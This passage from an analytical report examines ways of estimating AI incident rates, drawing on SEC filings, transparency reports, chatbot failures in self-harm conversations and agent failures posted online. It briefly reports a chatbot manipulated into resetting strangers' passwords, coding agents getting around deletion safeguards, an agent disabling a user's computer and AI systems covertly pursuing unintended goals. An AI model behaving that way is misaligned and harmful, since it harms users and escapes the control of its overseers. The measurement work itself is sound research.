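Other kinds of sources might help, though more news would not help much. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to AIM. An analyst could treat these as separate lists if AIM records which source each incident came from.

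### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compared the trackers' incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 of these companies.

Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company. OpenAI, which the study excluded as a private company, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filings from both before and after the event. Companies themselves reported only 33 of these (1.7%). *Whose Risks Count?* cites a similar result from Chincholikar and Chawla's *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026), which found specific disclosures for 1.3% of the incidents it traced into filings.

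For about half of the study's 1,901 incidents, a company involved either reported the incident or mentioned the same type of risk in its next regular filing. This figure does not measure the overlap, because it includes general warnings that don't record a specific incident. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support chatbot to reset passwords on other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's filing at the end of that month expanded its warning about AI agents but did not acknowledge the attack.

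The 33 reported incidents cannot give a two-list estimate either, because the researchers searched the filings only for incidents already in the trackers. They do not know how many other AI incidents the filings contain. If, for example, these companies' filings reported 60 AI incidents in all, the formula would give 1,901 × 60 / 33, or about 3,460 incidents. Each additional incident in the filings would add about 58 to the estimate.

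The error could also go in either direction. A very serious incident is likely to appear in both the news and a filing, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But journalists pay most attention to large companies, which can more easily decide that a single incident doesn't matter to investors. This could make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Filings are a particularly poor source for scams, deepfakes and other deliberate misuse. Such cases make up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could compare with filings. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, the records name no organisation that provided or deployed the AI.

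### Logged events and detected violations

AI companies also publish safety information outside securities filings, but they often count something other than harm. The 20 visa applications that Anthropic disclosed could count as 20 unwanted actions, one control incident or no harmful incidents. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, the agents took many separate actions that together make up one harmful incident.

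Regular transparency reports have the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses several of them to measure how often advanced AI goes wrong. For OpenAI, it combines complaints received under the EU's Digital Services Act, content moderation measures the company took on its own initiative, and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For Anthropic, it combines banned accounts with reports to the same centre. A ban may have stopped someone before they hurt anybody, and several complaints may concern the same piece of content.

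A change in policy can also distort the figures. In 2024, OpenAI removed a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and it recorded the removal of existing links as moderation. These removals made up more than 80% of the measures it took on its own initiative that year. The study excludes them because they would have made 2024 look exceptionally harmful and 2025 look greatly improved.

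Investment in detection is harder to correct for, because it changes the share of violations a company detects. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's combined count grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reported violations per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI detected the same share of violations in both years, the true rate also fell by about 12%. If better tools doubled that share, the true rate fell by about 56%. If the share halved, perhaps because users learned to avoid the filters, the true rate rose by about 75%.

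A company that spends more on detection can therefore look more dangerous than a careless competitor. To correct for this, the company would have to audit a random sample of the conversations its software did not flag. Another weakness of the OpenAI comparison is that part of the count covers only the EU and another part comes from an American reporting system, while the message total is not limited to either.

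### Failed conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm from usage, so they don't need incident reports. They ask how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support.

They first looked for such cases in two trackers:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
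| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |

AIM's 77 records for 2025 described three cases involving four people. The 12 AIID entries included three safety tests and three broad reports, each about many people or chatbots. A language model estimated the number of harms in each entry, which gave AIID a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, compared with two for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from two of the broad reports, including one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

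The paper does not say how many of the individual cases from 2025 are in both trackers. If all three of AIM's cases are among AIID's six, the two-list formula gives a total of 6. If only one is, it gives 18. These totals would cover cases that could make the news, a tiny and unusual part of what the researchers wanted to count.

Their usage estimate has three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services gives the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which rose from about 34 million to 243 million over the two years.
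2. **Relevant conversations.** In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Failures.** OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesired responses in tests. From these results, the researchers estimated a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million failed conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

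Exposure therefore tripled while failed conversations rose by two-thirds, so the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. (The paper writes the change in the rate as 3/1.7, which is upside down, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.)

The yearly totals hide a reversal during 2025. Here are the same calculations for single months, with the number of users in July interpolated:

| | US weekly users | Relevant conversations in the month | Failure rate | Failed conversations |
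|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | about 160 million | 1 million | 60% | 620,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

By these figures, there were no more failed conversations in December 2025 than in January 2024, despite seven times as many users. Someone who saw only the yearly totals would think the problem was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

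### Which assumptions matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The recalculated figures are approximate, since they use interpolated user numbers.

| Change to the calculation | Failed in 2024 | Failed in 2025 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 4 million | 60% to 33% |
| Count only ChatGPT | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 60% to 34% |
| 0.05% of weekly users have a relevant conversation, not 0.15% | 0.8 million | 1.3 million | 60% to 33% |
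| The 0.15% share was half as high in 2024 | 1.2 million | 4 million | 60% to 33% |
| Other companies' chatbots did not improve after July 2025 | 2.4 million | 5.2 million | 60% to 43% |
| Real conversations fail a tenth as often as the test conversations | 0.24 million | 0.4 million | 6% to 3.3% |

The number of users and the 0.15% share strongly affect the totals but barely affect the failure rate. The researchers calculated failures by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by a failure rate, so dividing failures by relevant conversations largely gives back that rate. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore reflects OpenAI's test results, weighted by how many people were using chatbots at the time.

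The 0.15% figure counts only people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out those who hint at such thoughts or ask about self-harm without suicidal intent. Someone may have several relevant conversations in a week, which would make the estimate too low. A conversation lasting more than a week, however, may count more than once. OpenAI published the figure in late 2025, and it may not describe users in early 2024. If the share was half as high then, failed conversations more than tripled between the two years instead of rising by two-thirds.

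Extending OpenAI's figures to its competitors becomes riskier over time. By December 2025, about 90 million of the estimated 243 million weekly users were on other services. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second-largest service. Character.AI is smaller, but it is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases, and its characters tend to agree with users. There is no obvious reason to think these products improved in the same months as ChatGPT. If none did, the overall failure rate fell to 43%, and about 430,000 conversations failed in December 2025 instead of 130,000.

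Web traffic also measures the number of users imperfectly. It misses people who use only an app, and adding services together double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

The failure rate is probably the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI describes its test material as "challenging self harm and suicide conversations", so chatbots probably fail more often in the tests than in ordinary conversations. If they fail ten times as often in the tests, the estimate for 2025 drops from 4 million to 400,000. Other problems could make the estimate too high or too low. OpenAI gave some results only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o. Some users choose a model other than the default, and older models become less reliable in long conversations, which are typical of the cases that reach the courts.

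The relative improvement is more believable than the totals, at least for ChatGPT. If OpenAI's tests exaggerate the failure rate by the same factor for every model, the exaggeration cancels out when comparing years. But the comparison would overstate the improvement if the newer models had learned to handle the test conversations better than real ones.

Mengesha and colleagues also ran a simulation to allow for errors in their estimates. It gave a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both were rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. The simulation draws the harm and exposure figures independently, even though the researchers had calculated one from the other. As a result, an error in the number of users adds uncertainty to the simulated failure rate, when it should mostly cancel out.

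### From a failed response to an incident

If a user ignores a chatbot's bad response and comes to no harm, the response is a hazard rather than an incident. The estimate of 4 million is therefore not a count of injuries, and comparing it with AIID's six cases does not show what share of incidents AIID covers.

To estimate incidents from failed conversations, an analyst needs the probability that a failed conversation contributes to an injury, which nobody has measured. Millions of bad responses are compatible with very different amounts of harm, as two invented probabilities show. A probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean 400 incidents in 2025, and six cases would be 1.5% of them. A probability of 1 in 100,000 would mean 40 incidents, and six cases would be 15%.

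The calculation could also miss harm. A person may come to depend on a chatbot that always gives the recommended response to an explicit mention of suicide, and the calculation would still count their conversations as successes. Chatbots may also prevent some deaths by persuading people to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis must subtract any harm that AI prevents, but their estimate covers only failures.

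They conclude that measuring harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies, because incident reports cannot capture enough of them. Researchers could ask people who had such conversations what happened afterwards, although those who died could not answer. Linking chatbot records to hospital and death records would be more informative but would raise serious privacy problems.

### Users, conversations, tokens or dollars

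The rate also depends on what the analyst divides by. For self-harm, relevant conversations are a good measure of exposure, because someone using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet is not exposed. Dividing by all users gives almost the same trend here, but only because the calculation assumes that a constant 0.15% of users had relevant conversations each week.

Studies of AI as a whole have to use broader measures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds an index of use from ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) that models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. By 2025, this index was 19 times its 2023 level, while an index of incidents, made up of AIID entries, lawsuits and the two companies' safety figures, was 3.8 times its 2023 level. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell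 by about 80%.

The size of the fall varies greatly with the measures chosen:

| Incidents | Divided by | Period | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | Combined index of use | 2023 to 2025 | 80% lower |
| AIID entries | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | 91% lower |
| Lawsuits | Business spending on AI models | 2023 to 2025 | 88% lower |
| OpenAI's moderation and reports | Daily ChatGPT messages | 2024 to 2025 | 12% lower |

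Business spending grew 25-fold, which explains the two largest falls. Such spending is a poor denominator for these incidents because most of them involve consumers. For example, a company could spend far more on automated coding without changing the number of teenagers who talk to chatbots.

Measuring harm per token can be misleading because a reasoning model may use many times more tokens to answer the same question. The rate would then fall even if users came to just as much harm. Google's token count also includes AI features in ordinary web searches. The number of active users, by contrast, stays the same when people start using a chatbot for hours a day instead of minutes.

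The researchers tested their result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both AIID and lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures, with very little data for 2023. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a single series, but it does not show that the true rate fell, because coverage may have declined in several series at once. For the true rate to have stayed the same, average coverage would have had to fall by about 80% in two years. That is a very large drop, but the researchers suspect that under-reporting to AIID is growing.

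### Agent failures that users post online

People who use AI agents sometimes post screenshots when something goes wrong, which creates a record even if no journalist or company reports it. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They included cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend, and related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

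Many of the 698 incidents caused harm. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. Others may have harmed nobody, so an analyst would have to screen the collection before comparing it with a list of AI incidents.

Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. But the number of posts is a poor measure of how much people used agents. If the number of posts roughly tracks people's willingness to report, incidents rose about 2.9-fold after correcting for that willingness. If the use of agents also tripled, incidents per use would have stayed about the same.

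The collection could be a useful second list, because many of these failures are too technical or too minor for the news. It would not be fully independent of the trackers, because journalists sometimes pick up cases from X, as they did when a Replit coding agent malfunctioned. The researchers chose X partly because it has many people who use AI professionally or are interested in AI safety, so a programmer who loses files is much more likely to appear in the collection than someone in a mental health crisis. Some posts may be false, since anyone can edit a screenshot, although a link to a conversation on the company's website is much harder to fake.

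Company logs would make it easier to check and match these posts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, browsing history and other sensitive records. They recommend that companies keep activity logs and information about the system and the tools it used, and make these records available to investigators. In one of their examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the computer unusable. Investigators might need the log to find the commands that caused the damage, and the user's post to learn that the computer no longer worked.

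A company could use such posts to estimate how many failures its own monitoring misses. Suppose investigators confirm 200 harmful incidents that users of one agent posted online, and the company's software had already flagged 40 of them. This would suggest that the software catches about 20% of harmful incidents. If it had flagged 5,000 confirmed incidents in total, the two-list estimate of all harmful incidents would be 25,000. That estimate would probably be too low, because dramatic failures, such as deleting a whole folder, are both easier for software to detect and more likely to make users post.
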